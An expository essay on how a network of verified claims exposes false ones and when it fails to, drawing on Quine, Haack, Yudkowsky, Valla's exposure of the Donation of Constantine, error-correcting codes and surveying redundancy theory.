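# How a network of verified claims exposes false ones, and when it fails to

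## The argument and its five premises

One argument in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge, evidence and the grounds of belief, concerns how people discover that something they believe or have just heard is false. Facts constrain one another. If a man slept in Albany on Tuesday night, he did not sleep in Brooklyn, and the hotel register and the clerk's memory both have to fit with where he was. A false claim among many true ones will therefore probably contradict some of them, and anyone who compares it with enough well-tested claims can catch it. Detectives and auditors routinely use this method, usually without stating what must be true for it to work.

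The familiar image of such a network as a web comes from the title of W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian's textbook, *The Web of Belief* (1978). They argue that people seldom judge a belief alone, but accept or reject it according to how well it fits everything else they believe. The web image shows how beliefs support each other, but not where an error would come to light and where it would stay hidden. The philosopher Susan Haack's comparison of evidence to a crossword puzzle, in *Clues to the Puzzle of Scientific Evidence* (2001), shows this better. The clues correspond to experience (what a person sees, hears or remembers), and the crossing entries to the person's other beliefs. A solver has reason to accept an entry when it fits both its clue and the entries that cross it. The surer those other entries are, and the more of the grid is complete, the stronger that reason is.

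The Nation's *How the Cryptic Grid Got Its Squares* explains that every letter in an ordinary American newspaper crossword is "checked", the setters' term for a letter that belongs to both an across word and a down word. Cryptic crosswords leave some letters of every word unchecked. According to the puzzle website Crossword Unclued (2009), the usual rules are that about half of each word's letters are checked and that no more than two unchecked letters appear in a row. A wrong letter in a checked square turns the crossing word into nonsense or stops it from answering its clue, but a wrong letter in an unchecked square affects no other word. The solver may learn of that mistake from the solution in the next day's paper, but Haack points out that inquiry has no printed solution to check against.

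Even in a grid with many crossings, it matters where they fall. In an example Haack uses for another purpose, several people are working on one puzzle, and some think 4 across is INTENT while others think it is INTERN. The two words share their first four letters, so no number of correct crossings there would settle the dispute, but one at the fifth or sixth letter would.

In this argument, a *claim* is a statement that is true or false. A *constraint* is a relation among claims that rules out some combinations of true and false. For example, "he was in Albany at nine" and "he was in Brooklyn at nine" can both be false but cannot both be true. A *check* uses a constraint to compare a claim with other claims. A *verified claim* is one that someone has accepted after testing it on its own, though it still has a small probability of being wrong. Haack's crossword solvers write some entries in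 ink and others in pencil, and a pencilled entry counts for less, whether it agrees or clashes with its neighbour.

A *contradiction* is a set of claims that cannot all be true, and *consistency* is the absence of contradiction. *Coherence* requires more than consistency, because the claims must also support one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* gives three beliefs that are consistent but don't support one another: that Joan is sitting, that 2 + 2 = 4, and that tomorrow is Wednesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives three claims that do: (A) John was at the scene of the robbery, (B) he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and (C) he deposited a large sum the next day. None of these follows logically from the others, but each is more likely given the other two. The philosopher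 C. I. Lewis, whose model was the agreement of witnesses, defined coherence this way: P(A | B and C) > P(A), and likewise for B and for C.

Now suppose that someone asserts a false claim whose neighbours in the network are true. The argument concludes that people will probably expose it, given five premises:

1. The false claim conflicts with other facts.
2. People have verified enough of those facts.
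3. Someone can find the conflict at a bearable cost.
4. Whoever finds the conflict can trace it to the false claim.
5. The checks do not share the false claim's error.

One premise is that a false claim conflicts with facts other than the one it misstates. Its conflict with the misstated fact can't expose it, because that fact is still in question. The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky defends the premise by pointing to the traces that events leave in one another. Where the premise fails, the false claim is like a letter in a crossword square that belongs to only one word. Someone who knew every other truth in the network would still have no grounds to reject it.

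The conflicting facts may also exist without anyone having established them. *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example "Jane Austen wrote ten sentences on November 17th, 1807". This is presumably either true or false, but nobody has any belief that bears on the exact number, and probably nobody ever will. Someone who made up the figure would run little risk of being caught. In the crossword, the crossing entry is still blank. Haack counts completeness as part of the quality of evidence, and she warns that gaps can leave a conclusion weakly supported and also tend to make the remaining evidence point to a false one.

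A false claim can stay accepted even though verified facts contradict it, because nobody has compared those facts, nobody can find the contradiction, or the search would take too much work. Quine and Ullian describe an old lady who trusts her solicitor although she already has clear evidence that he is cheating her, because she has never compared one thing she knows with another. The same can happen to a whole science. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on plant hybrids in the journal of a natural science society in Moravia, where, as Haack recounts, they went unread for decades. His results were evidence against the theory that inheritance blends the parents' traits, but a biologist who had never opened that journal could not notice the conflict.

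Someone who finds a contradiction must still choose which of several claims to reject. With nothing to guide the choice, they may discard a true claim and keep the false one, which leaves the network worse than it was before the check. Quine and Ullian observe that when a single observation conflicts with a theory that has agreed with countless earlier ones, people will probably set the observation aside. That is usually sensible, but when the observation was right, the comparison has led them to reject a truth.

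The last premise is the easiest to overlook, because the claims still agree when it fails. Suppose a crossword solver wrote in 3 down only because it matched a letter of 12 across. The match is then no evidence for 12 across. Haack excludes such cases by requiring that the reasons for a claim have warrant apart from the claim itself. A single outside source can also introduce an error into several checks. Haack's example is a series of experiments that seemed to show a homeopathic dilution acting on blood cells. One observer had apparently made all the supporting observations. If that observer was mistaken, as investigators from the journal *Nature* maintained, then all those observations were wrong, however many there were.

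The word "probably" in the conclusion depends heavily on this premise. If *k* checks would each reveal the false claim with probability *c*, and they miss independently, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − *c*)^*k*. With *c* = 0.5 and *k* = 5, that is about 3 per cent. If a single shared fault decides whether all five work, the chance stays at 50 per cent, so the four extra checks don't help.

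### Detecting, locating, correcting and confirming

A check can detect an error without locating it, though people may still say that it "found the error". Engineers who send messages over noisy lines have had to be stricter about this difference. Their simplest device is the parity bit, an extra digit that makes the number of 1s in a message even. In an example from the University of New Brunswick's *Introduction to Error Detection and Correction*, the sender transmits 0101100 as 01011001, and noise turns it into 01010001. The receiver counts three 1s, which is odd, so there must be an error, but it could be in any of the eight digits.

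Crossing checks can locate an error. The University of Miskolc's *Error Detection and Correction* describes arranging the digits in a grid and giving every row and column a parity bit. If one digit is wrong, the parity checks fail for its row and its column, and the wrong digit is where they meet.

Ordinary claims rarely form such a tidy grid. Quine and Ullian give the example of a murder with three suspects. Abbott has an alibi in the register of a respectable Albany hotel. Babbitt's brother-in-law testifies that Babbitt was visiting him in Brooklyn. Cabot claims he was at a ski meet but has only his own word for it. So an investigator believes that Abbott is innocent, that Babbitt is innocent, and that one of the three did it. Then television footage shows Cabot at the ski meet, and the investigator comes to believe that he is innocent too. These four beliefs cannot all be true, but any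 three of them can, so comparing them two at a time would not reveal the contradiction.

Logic alone cannot identify the false belief, so Quine and Ullian compare the grounds for the four beliefs. The footage is conclusive and the hotel register is good evidence, but the brother-in-law may be lying, and a fourth person may have stood to gain from the death. That leaves two candidates for the false belief, and because the evidence is so thin, Quine and Ullian would suspend judgement on both.

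Correcting an error means replacing a false claim with the true one. For a binary digit, finding the error is enough, since a digit that should not be 1 should be 0. For most claims, knowing that the claim is false is not enough to establish what is true. If the investigator gives up the belief that one of the three suspects committed the murder, the remaining beliefs are consistent, but the investigator still does not know who did it.

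Correcting errors also takes more checking than detecting them. A code's distance is the smallest number of digit flips that turns one permitted message into another. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, a code needs a distance of *d* + 1 to detect up to *d* errors, and 2*d* + 1 to correct them. A parity bit gives a distance of 2, which is enough to detect one error but not to correct it. A distance of 3 is enough to correct one error, but the receiver has to assume there was only one. If there were two, the nearest permitted message may be the wrong one, and changing the received message to match it adds another error.

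A claim can pass a check and still be false. If two digits flip, the parity stays even and the receiver accepts a corrupted message. A well-known crossword shows the same problem. Jeremiah Farrell's *Election Day Puzzle, 1996* (1996) gave readers of *The New York Times* a grid in which 39 across could be either CLINTON or BOBDOLE. The two names differ in all seven letters, so Farrell wrote seven crossing clues with two good answers each. The "black Halloween animal" was a CAT or a BAT, and the purchase from a sewing shop was YARN or YARD. Very few solvers realised at the time that there was a second solution, according to Crossword Unclued (2009).

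A solver who had written the losing candidate's name saw all seven crossings agree. Those checks did not support the answer, because the wrong name was bound to pass them. Passing a check supports a claim only to the extent that the claim, if false, would have been likely to fail it.

### Two theories that the argument does not need

The checking argument takes claims to be true or false whatever the network contains, so a falsehood that coheres with everything around it is an error that the checks have missed. The argument can therefore stay out of the dispute over the coherence theory of truth, which holds that a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of propositions. Bertrand Russell objected that "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with *some* set of propositions too. Defenders of the theory reply that the specified set has to be one that people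 actually believe, and nobody believes the set that would make Austen a murderer.

The philosopher Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that if coherence is the test of truth, then truth must consist in coherence. Otherwise, he reasoned, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might fail to match reality, and coherence would not be a real test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Rescher replied that this follows only if the test is infallible. A good but fallible test can sometimes give the wrong result. The checking argument uses coherence only as a fallible test, which is why its conclusion contains the word "probably".

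Coherentism is a different theory, about justification. In its strongest form, it holds that a belief is justified if and only if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. Critics ask why agreement inside a system should show anything about the world outside it, and they add that two incompatible systems could be equally coherent. These objections would defeat the checking argument if the claims in its network were supported only by their agreement with each other, but each verified claim has also passed a test of its own. These tests play the role of the clues in a crossword. The University of Southampton's *Justification* explains Haack's point that you cannot "just write in any set of words that fit the grid".

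Several theories of justification can supply that outside support. On Haack's view, experience and mutual support both contribute to justification. Weak foundationalists hold that coherence can strengthen beliefs which already have some warrant, perhaps very little, but cannot create warrant from nothing. The argument works with any of these theories, because it requires only that contradictory claims cannot all be true and that there is some reason, from whatever source, to trust most of the claims that a given claim is checked against. Many opponents of coherentism accept that incoherent beliefs are not justified, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that this does not make them coherentists. A rule against incoherence does not require coherence, since some beliefs, such as that Joan is sitting and that tomorrow is Wednesday, are neither coherent nor incoherent with each other.

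## Why a false claim conflicts with other facts

Other facts can expose a false claim only if some of them would have been different had the claim been true. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in the essay *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008) that such facts are more common than liars suppose, because events leave traces in other events. A liar who misstates one event leaves its traces unchanged, and often fails to imagine all the other facts that would also need misstating. Yudkowsky points out that courts have convicted rapists years after the crime on evidence the rapists did not realise they could leave.

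One lie may then require others. In Yudkowsky's example, a man explains an absence by claiming that he was on a business trip. When someone asks about the trip, he says he can't discuss it because it involved confidential negotiations with a major client. That answer implies that his boss chose him for important work. The questioner is delighted and wants to call the boss to thank him, so the man has to add that the boss is out of the office, which one phone call could disprove.

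Yudkowsky concedes that some lies never come to light and that some links between facts are far too weak to use. By his figure, a penny on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. Nobody could tell from studying the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails, because quantum uncertainty and thermal noise far exceed this effect. The penny also pulls on the Moon whichever way up it lies, so the only evidence of how it landed would be the difference between the two pulls, which is even smaller.

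### What it takes to expose a claim

The premise can now be put more exactly. Let F be a false claim, and let K be a set of true claims that does not include the denial of F. K can expose F only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- K and F together entail a contradiction.
- K makes F very improbable, so that P(F | K), the probability of F given K, is close to zero.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how K can make F improbable:

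P(F | K) / P(not-F | K) = [P(F) / P(not-F)] × [P(K | F) / P(K | not-F)]

The left-hand side is the odds on F after taking K into account, and P(F) / P(not-F) is the odds beforehand. The last factor is the probability of K if F is true divided by its probability if F is false. A listener who trusts the speaker might start by giving F odds of 9 to 1. If K is half as probable when F is true as when it is false, the odds should fall to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82 per cent. If K is a thousand times less probable when F is true, the probability of F should fall below 1 per cent. If K is equally probable either way, the odds don't change, as in practice with the penny and the Moon.

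K usually has to include general claims as well as particular ones. For example, a pebble's jagged shape conflicts with the claim that it came from a beach only if K also includes the claim that waves wear stones smooth.

Yudkowsky's example shows how easily a person can assume such a link. He imagines telling a geologist that a pebble came from a beach at Half Moon Bay, California. The geologist calls him a liar, perhaps because the pebble is the wrong kind of rock or isn't worn enough. In a later essay, *Dark Side Epistemology*, the pebble really comes from a driveway, and he again suggests that a geologist might detect the lie if told it came from a beach. A geologist then commented that most driveway pebbles do come from beaches, so geologists couldn't tell the two apart, though they could tell either from a mountain pebble. Yudkowsky added the correction to the essay and called it a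 "Case in point".

Suppose that 95 per cent of beach pebbles and 90 per cent of driveway pebbles are smooth. If someone passes off a smooth driveway pebble as a beach pebble, its smoothness makes the lie slightly more credible, because beach pebbles are slightly more likely to be smooth. Now suppose that 90 per cent of mountain pebbles are jagged but only 2 per cent of beach pebbles are. If someone passes off a jagged mountain pebble as a beach pebble, the geologist has good reason to doubt the claim, because a beach pebble is 45 times less likely to be jagged than a mountain pebble.

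The correction supports Yudkowsky's point that people who know little about pebbles can't tell which lies about them are safe. But the same ignorance can mislead someone trying to catch the liar, because a link that seems obvious may not exist. One reader of *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* raised a similar doubt about Yudkowsky's larger claim that a single pebble implies the laws of physics. The reader argued that electromagnetic and nuclear forces hold a pebble together, and that gravity is so weak by comparison that an almost identical pebble could exist under a very different law of gravity. Another reader replied that without gravity, matter would never have gathered into stars and planets, so there would be no pebbles. That reply shows that a pebble is evidence for some kind of gravity, but not that it could expose a false claim about which law gravity follows.

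### Strongly and weakly constrained claims

A claim is *strongly constrained* if many discoverable facts would probably have been different had its truth value been different, and *weakly constrained* if few would. Suppose a woman alone in a room tosses a coin, sees tails, and puts the coin back in her pocket without telling anyone. If she later says it came up heads, she contradicts nothing that anyone else knows. Claims about private thoughts are also weakly constrained if nobody acted on the thoughts. A man who says he was thinking about his mother as he crossed the street is very unlikely to be contradicted, unless he adds something that others can check, such as that he then telephoned her.

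A liar's risk grows with each detail he adds, because each one is linked to other facts that could contradict it. "I was travelling in March" is consistent with many possible hotel registers and bank statements, while "I spent the night of 12 March at the Grand Hotel in Albany" is consistent with far fewer. A liar can therefore reduce his risk somewhat by being vague.

How strongly other facts constrain a claim also depends on what people know. Yudkowsky expected that many lies about how a pregnancy came about would fail as genetic testing became more common. The facts in the cells were there all along, but earlier generations could not read them. In *Dark Side Epistemology* he adds that a claim which looks arbitrary to one person may be "nailed down by a dozen linkages" for someone who knows more. To a biologist, he argues, the claim that someone designed the human body conflicts with the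 structure of the retina, the brain and the proteins. (Someone who wants to keep such a claim may start denying the general laws that link the facts.)

Many lies succeed because nobody cares enough to check, as readers of his first essay objected. This is compatible with the premise, which is only that the conflict exists.

### The Donation of Constantine

The Donation of Constantine, a medieval forgery, shows how many facts can conflict with one strongly constrained claim. It is a decree written in the name of the Roman emperor Constantine, who ruled in the early fourth century. It gives Sylvester, the bishop of Rome, and all later popes the imperial palace in Rome, the city itself, and the provinces of Italy and the western regions. In the story behind it, Sylvester has baptised Constantine and cured him of leprosy. The decree probably dates from shortly after the middle of the eighth century.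 According to Christopher Coleman's introduction to the treatise that discredited it, almost everyone accepted it as genuine from the ninth century to the fifteenth, and at least ten popes cited it.

The Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla wrote that treatise in 1440, and Coleman translated it as *The treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922). Valla was not neutral, since he was secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, who was contesting Italian territory with Pope Eugenius IV. Nicholas of Cusa had attacked the document about seven years earlier with some of the same arguments, but Valla's treatise was more thorough, and it persuaded the world at large.

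Valla attacked two claims which are easy to confuse: that Constantine issued this document, and that he gave the western empire to the pope. A forger could describe a gift that really took place, so proof of forgery would not show that there was no gift. These are some of the conflicts that bear on whether Constantine issued the document:

| In the document or its heading | Conflicting fact | What Valla relied on |
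|---|---|---|
| Constantinople is already one of the chief sees of the Church. | Constantine has not yet built the city. | A later passage in the same document |
| Constantine decides together with his "satraps". | Rome had no officials with that title. | His reading of Roman history, and the wording of Roman decrees |
| The new city will stand in the "province of Byzantia". | Byzantium was a town, in Thrace. | Geography |
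| The Church receives estates in "Judea". | The name fell out of use after the destruction of Jerusalem. | The history of the Jews |
| The text comes from the *Life of Sylvester*. | The *Life* does not contain it. | Copies of the *Life*, which almost every cathedral used on Sylvester's feast day |

The passages about Constantinople come closest to a strict contradiction. Early in the document, Constantine places the bishop of Rome above the sees of Alexandria, Antioch, Jerusalem and Constantinople. Near the end, he says he plans to build a city in his own name. Valla noticed the conflict. To see it, a reader needs to know only that the planned city was Constantinople and that a city cannot have a bishop before it exists.

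The case of the satraps rests on probability. Valla could say only that he did not remember reading of a Roman satrap, even in the provinces. This counts as evidence because he had read so widely that he would probably have come across one if emperors had consulted them. Coleman notes that people in Rome did not use the word for high officials until the mid-eighth century, about four hundred years after Constantine.

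Valla also suspected the forger of trying to avoid such conflicts. The forger names a few of the emperor's garments and then gives the pope "all the imperial raiment", which Valla took as a way to avoid mistakes about the rest. In the document, Constantine places the original above the body of Saint Peter. Valla thought the forger chose the tomb so that nobody would dare to look there, or so that anyone who did would assume the parchment had rotted.

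The claim that Constantine gave Pope Sylvester the western empire was much harder to protect from contrary evidence. A transfer of power on that scale would have brought new governors, new coins and probably wars. Valla asked which governors Sylvester had appointed and who had later driven the popes out. He found no answer in any history, though historians had preserved the names of Roman consuls and tribunes, and even of the commanders of Athens and Thebes. He owned many gold coins of Constantine and later emperors, but nobody reported seeing a coin from a pope who ruled the empire. The lack of records is strong evidence against the gift, because it would almost certainly have left some. We can't learn anything from the lack of a record of the woman's coin toss, since there would be none whether the coin came up heads or tails.

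The gift also conflicts directly with a statement by the historian Eutropius, who lived through the reigns of Constantine's sons. Describing a peace treaty in which the emperor Jovian surrendered territory to Persia, Eutropius wrote that Rome had never before given up any part of its empire. He could hardly have written that if Constantine had given away the whole West a few decades earlier.

### Where Valla's own facts were wrong

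Each of these conflicts is only as reliable as the claims Valla set against the Donation, and some of those claims were false. Valla promised to give his opponents' case "the mortal blow" by showing that Constantine had been a Christian since boyhood, long before Sylvester became pope. He relied on the *Church History* of Eusebius, a bishop of Constantine's time, and on a letter attributed to Sylvester's predecessor, Melchiades. Coleman points out that the letter is as obvious a forgery as the Donation. He adds that Valla overstated what Eusebius wrote in the *Church History* and seems not to have known his *Life of Constantine*, which places the emperor's conversion in 312.

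Other objections depended on a faulty copy of the document. Valla ridiculed a phrase about people "subject to the government of the Roman church", asking how they could be subjects of the Church before Constantine made them so. In better copies, they are subject to the emperor. A copyist had created the conflict, so it was not evidence of who wrote the original.

Other details that Valla dismissed as bad Latin later helped scholars date the document. He complained that the author used *seu*, which means "or" in classical Latin, where the sense required "and", but eighth-century writers often used it for "and". He could make nothing of the word *banna*, which appears in the best copies as *banda*, the word those writers used for flags. From these and many similar details, scholars concluded that the author most probably worked in the papal chancellery, the office that drafted the popes' documents,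 under Pope Paul I, between 757 and 767.

Valla also missed a conflict that would have helped his case more than his "mortal blow". The document's story depends on Sylvester having baptised Constantine, but Jerome, a scholar of the early Church, recorded that another bishop, Eusebius of Nicomedia, baptised the emperor near the end of his life. Valla cites Jerome elsewhere in the treatise as an authority against other Roman legends, but according to Coleman he did not know this passage.

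## Redundancy: how many checks a network contains

Before taking any readings, surveyors can calculate how many checks a planned network of measurements will contain and how large a mistake those checks will probably reveal. Nobody could have similarly calculated in advance how many facts would conflict with the Donation of Constantine.

Differences in height are the simplest case. Suppose a surveyor makes three claims: B is 2.000 metres above A, C is 3.000 metres above B, and A is 5.000 metres below C. Walking from A to B to C and back to A returns you to the height where you began, so the three differences must add up to zero, as they do here: 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. If the surveyor misreads the second difference as 3.010 metres, the sum is 10 millimetres, so at least one of the claims must be wrong.

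### Counting the loops

*A new approach to gross error detection for GPS networks* (Dalfó and Fiol, 2018) calls this constraint the "loop law". It applies only where the measurements form a loop. A connected network without loops is a tree, and a tree with *n* points has exactly *n* − 1 measurements, just enough to give every point one height relative to a starting point. No measurement in a tree can contradict the others, so if a surveyor misreads one, every point beyond it gets the wrong height and nothing in the results looks odd.

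Each further measurement joins two points that already have a route between them, so it closes a loop. A connected network with *n* points and *m* measurements therefore has a redundancy of

*m* − (*n* − 1) = *m* − *n* + 1.

A network's redundancy is the number of independent loops it contains, meaning loops whose sums do not follow from the sums of the others. Four points with all six possible measurements contain seven loops (four triangles and three with four sides), but only 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 of them are independent. If three of the triangles add up to zero, the fourth triangle and the four-sided loops must too, so the surveyor learns nothing new by adding them up.

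A network can contain many checks and still have a measurement that lies on no loop. Suppose a city has a dense network of height measurements, and a single line runs from it to a village. Every loop in the city may close perfectly while the village's height is wrong by a metre. *Satellite Autonomous Clock Fault Monitoring with Inter-Satellite Ranges Using Euclidean Distance Matrices* (2025) describes a similar gap in a method that looks for faulty clocks by comparing the distances satellites measure between one another. If too few pairs of satellites take measurements, some faults become unobservable, and it may be necessary to compare the distances with predicted orbits instead, which doesn't depend on whether the measurements agree with one another.

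Redundancy also shrinks when more unknowns have to be estimated from the same data. Teunissen (2024), in *Network Quality Control*, considers two surveys that recorded the heights of the same *n* points. If both surveys used the same zero level, each point gives one check. If their zero levels differ by an unknown amount, estimating that amount from the same heights uses up one check and leaves *n* − 1. With a single shared point, no checks are left, because any disagreement could be due to the zero levels, and Teunissen calls such a result "infinitely unreliable".

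The same thing happens with a witness whose watch may have been wrong by an unknown amount. A single time he reports can't contradict the other evidence, since the watch could explain any gap, but the interval between two reported times can, because it doesn't depend on how the watch was set.

### How much of an error shows

Loops almost never add up to exactly zero, because every measurement contains a small random error. Surveyors deal with this by *least-squares adjustment*. They choose the heights that best fit the measurements, meaning those with the smallest sum of squared residuals. A *residual* is the difference between a measurement and the value the adjusted heights imply for it.

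In the triangle with the 10-millimetre mistake, nothing distinguishes the three measurements, so the adjustment changes each by a third of the total, or 3.3 millimetres. The residual of the faulty measurement therefore contains only a third of the mistake, and its adjusted value is still 6.7 millimetres too large.

The Dutch geodesist W. Baarda built a theory of reliability on this fact in the late 1960s to determine how well a given network would reveal mistakes. Geodesy is the science of measuring the Earth and fixing positions on it. *The Reliability of Block Triangulation* (Forstner, 1985) explains the theory with a *redundancy number*, *r*, for each measurement, which is the share of an error in that measurement that appears in its own residual. It ranges from 0, for a measurement that nothing can check, to 1, for one that the rest of the network checks fully. The redundancy numbers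 add up to the redundancy of the network.

When the measurements are independent and equally precise, there is a simple way to work out *r*. Let σ be the standard deviation of a measurement's random error, and imagine predicting one measurement from all the others. If the variance of that prediction is *R*σ², then

*r* = 1 / (1 + *R*).

In the triangle, the prediction for one side is the sum of the other two, so their variances add, which gives *R* = 2 and *r* = 1/3. With four points and all six measurements, any two points are also connected by two indirect routes of two measurements each. Averaging the predictions from these routes halves the variance, which gives *R* = 1 and *r* = 1/2. The remaining measurement connects the intermediate points of the two routes and, by symmetry, does not improve the prediction. If the direct measurement is the only route between two points, it cannot be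 predicted from the others, so *R* is infinite and *r* = 0.

If every measurement is a one-ohm resistor, *R* is exactly the electrical resistance between a measurement's two ends through the rest of the circuit. Like any resistance, it adds up along a wire and falls when there are parallel wires. *Effective Resistances, Statistical Leverage, and Applications to Linear Equation Solving* (2010) shows that resistances in such a circuit are proportional to statistical leverage, the share of a measurement's error that a least-squares fit absorbs.

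A result in *Discrete curvature on graphs from the effective resistance* (2022) explains *r* without electricity. If we pick a tree at random from all the trees that connect every point of the network, *r* is the probability that the tree omits the measurement. The triangle has three such trees, each omitting a different side, so *r* is again 1/3. A measurement on no loop belongs to every tree because no other path connects its two ends, and the network can't check it for the same reason.

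### The smallest error the checks will probably find

A surveyor has to decide when a residual is too large to be chance. In the absence of a mistake, the residual has a standard deviation of σ√*r*. A mistake of size *E* shifts it by *rE*, which is *E*√*r*/σ of those standard deviations. Teunissen gives the usual settings for height and position networks: a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent for each measurement, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the mistake. To have so few false alarms, the surveyor must ignore any residual below 3.29 standard deviations. To exceed that threshold 80 per cent of the time, the mistake must shift the residual by another 0.84. The two add up to 4.13, so the smallest mistake that the surveyor will find with 80 per cent probability is

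*E* = 4.13σ / √*r*.

For the triangle, this limit is 7.2σ. If σ is 1 millimetre, the surveyor will almost certainly notice the 10-millimetre mistake. If σ is 3 millimetres, the limit rises to about 21 millimetres, and the surveyor will notice the same mistake less than one time in ten.

The following table applies the formula to networks in which the surveyor has measured every pair of points. *Metrized graphs, electrical networks, and Fourier analysis* shows that the resistance between any two points of such a network is 2/*n*, so *r* = 1 − 2/*n*. The last column gives (1 − *r*)*E*, the part of a mistake of that size that remains in the adjusted value if the surveyor misses it.

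| Points | Measurements | Independent loops | *r* | Smallest mistake found with 80% probability | Part left in the adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 7.2σ | 4.8σ |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 5.8σ | 2.9σ |
| 10 | 45 | 36 | 0.80 | 4.6σ | 0.9σ |
| 20 | 190 | 171 | 0.90 | 4.4σ | 0.4σ |
| 100 | 4,950 | 4,851 | 0.98 | 4.2σ | 0.1σ |

Extra checks soon stop helping much. Going from one loop to 36 lowers the detection limit by about a third, and thousands more loops lower it by less than another tenth. The limit can never fall below 4.13σ, because the measurement has its own random error even when the rest of the network predicts its value perfectly. Ordinary claims have a similar limit. If a witness says something happened "around nine", no amount of knowledge about the evening will expose an error of five minutes.

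The last column improves much faster. In a dense network a mistake just below the limit does little harm, since the other measurements outweigh it. So the later checks still help, mainly by making undetected mistakes less damaging.

Real networks are much sparser than most of those in the table. The German mapping agency BKG lists 10,568 measurements and a redundancy of 2,436 for the European height network of 2007, which gives an average *r* of about 0.23. The previous version had 4,263 measurements and a redundancy of 1,200, an average of 0.28. Most of the added measurements were needed to determine the heights of added points, so the average measurement became slightly harder to check even though the network more than doubled in size. At *r* = 0.23 the limit is about 8.6σ. Testing all 10,568 measurements at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would also flag about 11 that contain no mistake.

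Forstner reports similar averages, between 0.2 and 0.5, for surveys that fix points on the ground from overlapping aerial photographs. Individual measurements in those surveys often have an *r* below 0.1, so less than a tenth of a mistake shows up where it was made. With slightly different settings for the test, he puts the detection limit at about 6σ when *r* is 0.5, rising to 13σ when *r* is 0.1. A rule of thumb that errors above 3σ will stand out is therefore badly wrong for such networks.

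All these figures assume that the random errors are independent. *Reliability Measures for Correlated Observations* concludes that the traditional redundancy numbers are "much too optimistic" when the errors are correlated.

### Which measurement is wrong

The residuals also determine whether a surveyor can tell which measurement is wrong. In the triangle, an error of 1 in any side produces three residuals of the same size, 1/3, so the surveyor learns that there is a mistake but not which side it is in.

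With four points and all six measurements, the pattern is more informative. An error of 1 in the measurement between points 1 and 2 leaves these residuals:

- 0.5 on the faulty measurement
- 0.25 on each of the four measurements that share one end with it
- 0 on the measurement between points 3 and 4

The largest residual is now on the faulty measurement, and dividing it by *r* gives the size of the mistake, 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. Random errors also change the residuals, so if the mistake is small, the largest residual may still be on another measurement.

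Leaving out one measurement can destroy that advantage for some of the others. Teunissen works through a network with four points and five measurements, where nobody has measured between points 1 and 4. The network has two independent loops, so a surveyor can detect an error in any measurement, and an error between points 2 and 3 still produces its largest residual on that measurement. But an error of 1 between points 1 and 2 produces a residual of 0.375 both there and between points 1 and 3. These two measurements are the only ones that reach point 1, so every loop that contains one contains the other. The surveyor could tell them apart by adding another measurement to point 1, but not by using more precise instruments.

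Forstner illustrates the same progression with lines of sight from known stations to a new point. Two lines fix the point, a third makes it possible to detect a mistake, and a fourth to locate it. This holds only if the lines cross at good angles. If several are nearly parallel, they check each other well in one direction and hardly at all in the other. Forstner warns that such weak spots can occur even in networks with high redundancy.

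Dalfó and Fiol use loops alone to find and correct a mistake in an example network of six points and nine measurements, which give four independent loops. They change the measurement between points 2 and 6 from 1 to 2, then score each point by how badly the loops through it fail to close. Three four-sided loops include the faulty measurement, and points 2 and 6 score highest because they are the only points on all three. Dalfó and Fiol then vary the measurement between them until every loop closes, which happens at the original value of 1. The example contains no random error, which makes the task easier than in the field.

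In a large survey a loop may be hundreds of kilometres long, and a failure to close doesn't show where the mistake is. *An examination of the Australian Height Datum* assessed 1,366 loops in Australia's height network and found 15 to 20 that missed closing by more than half a metre, mostly in the interior of the continent. The study then added heights derived from satellite positioning as further checks, to try to isolate the sections at fault. Coastal lines are harder to check because surveyors can't run a levelling line across the sea. An inland line usually lies between two loops, but a coastal line has a loop only on its landward side.

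### Claims that are simply true or false

A height can be slightly wrong, but most claims in this argument are either true or false, and the same count of loops applies to them. Suppose each of four politicians belongs to one of two parties, and a journalist reports for each of the six pairs whether the two belong to the same party or different ones. If the reports are true, the number of "different" reports around any loop of politicians must be even, because each one means crossing from one party to the other and the loop ends where it began. Each loop therefore gives a parity check, like the one on the digits of a message, and again three of these checks are independent.

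Each independent parity check rules out half of the combinations that the others allow, so each new check is as effective as the last, unlike the checks on heights. The six reports have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and the three independent checks leave 64 / 2³ = 8. If the journalist had filled in the reports by tossing a coin, the reports would have a 1 in 8 chance of passing all the checks. In general, a random error passes *c* independent parity checks with a probability of about 2^−*c*. Ten checks let through about one random error in a thousand, and twenty about one in a million.

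A parity check rules out half of all combinations of true and false claims, but ordinary constraints often rule out much less. For example, "he was in Albany at nine" and "he was in Brooklyn at nine" can't both be true, but the other three combinations are possible, so a random combination passes with a probability of 3/4. Ten separate constraints of this kind let through nearly 6 per cent of random combinations, more than fifty times as many as ten parity checks.

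Errors are also seldom random. Usually a few claims are wrong and the rest are right, and then it matters which combinations the checks allow. In 1950 Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories who was tired of errors from a punched-card reader, published codes designed for this situation. In his seven-bit code, a pattern of seven binary digits is valid if the number of 1s is even in each of these groups:

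- places 1, 3, 5 and 7
- places 2, 3, 6 and 7
- places 4, 5, 6 and 7

Of the 128 possible patterns, 128 / 2³ = 16 are valid. Any two valid patterns differ in at least three places (the code has a distance of 3), so the checks detect every error in one or two places. If only one place is wrong, the checks also locate it. For example, if a single error makes only the groups that start at places 1 and 4 fail, the error is in place 5, the only place in both of those groups but not in the third.

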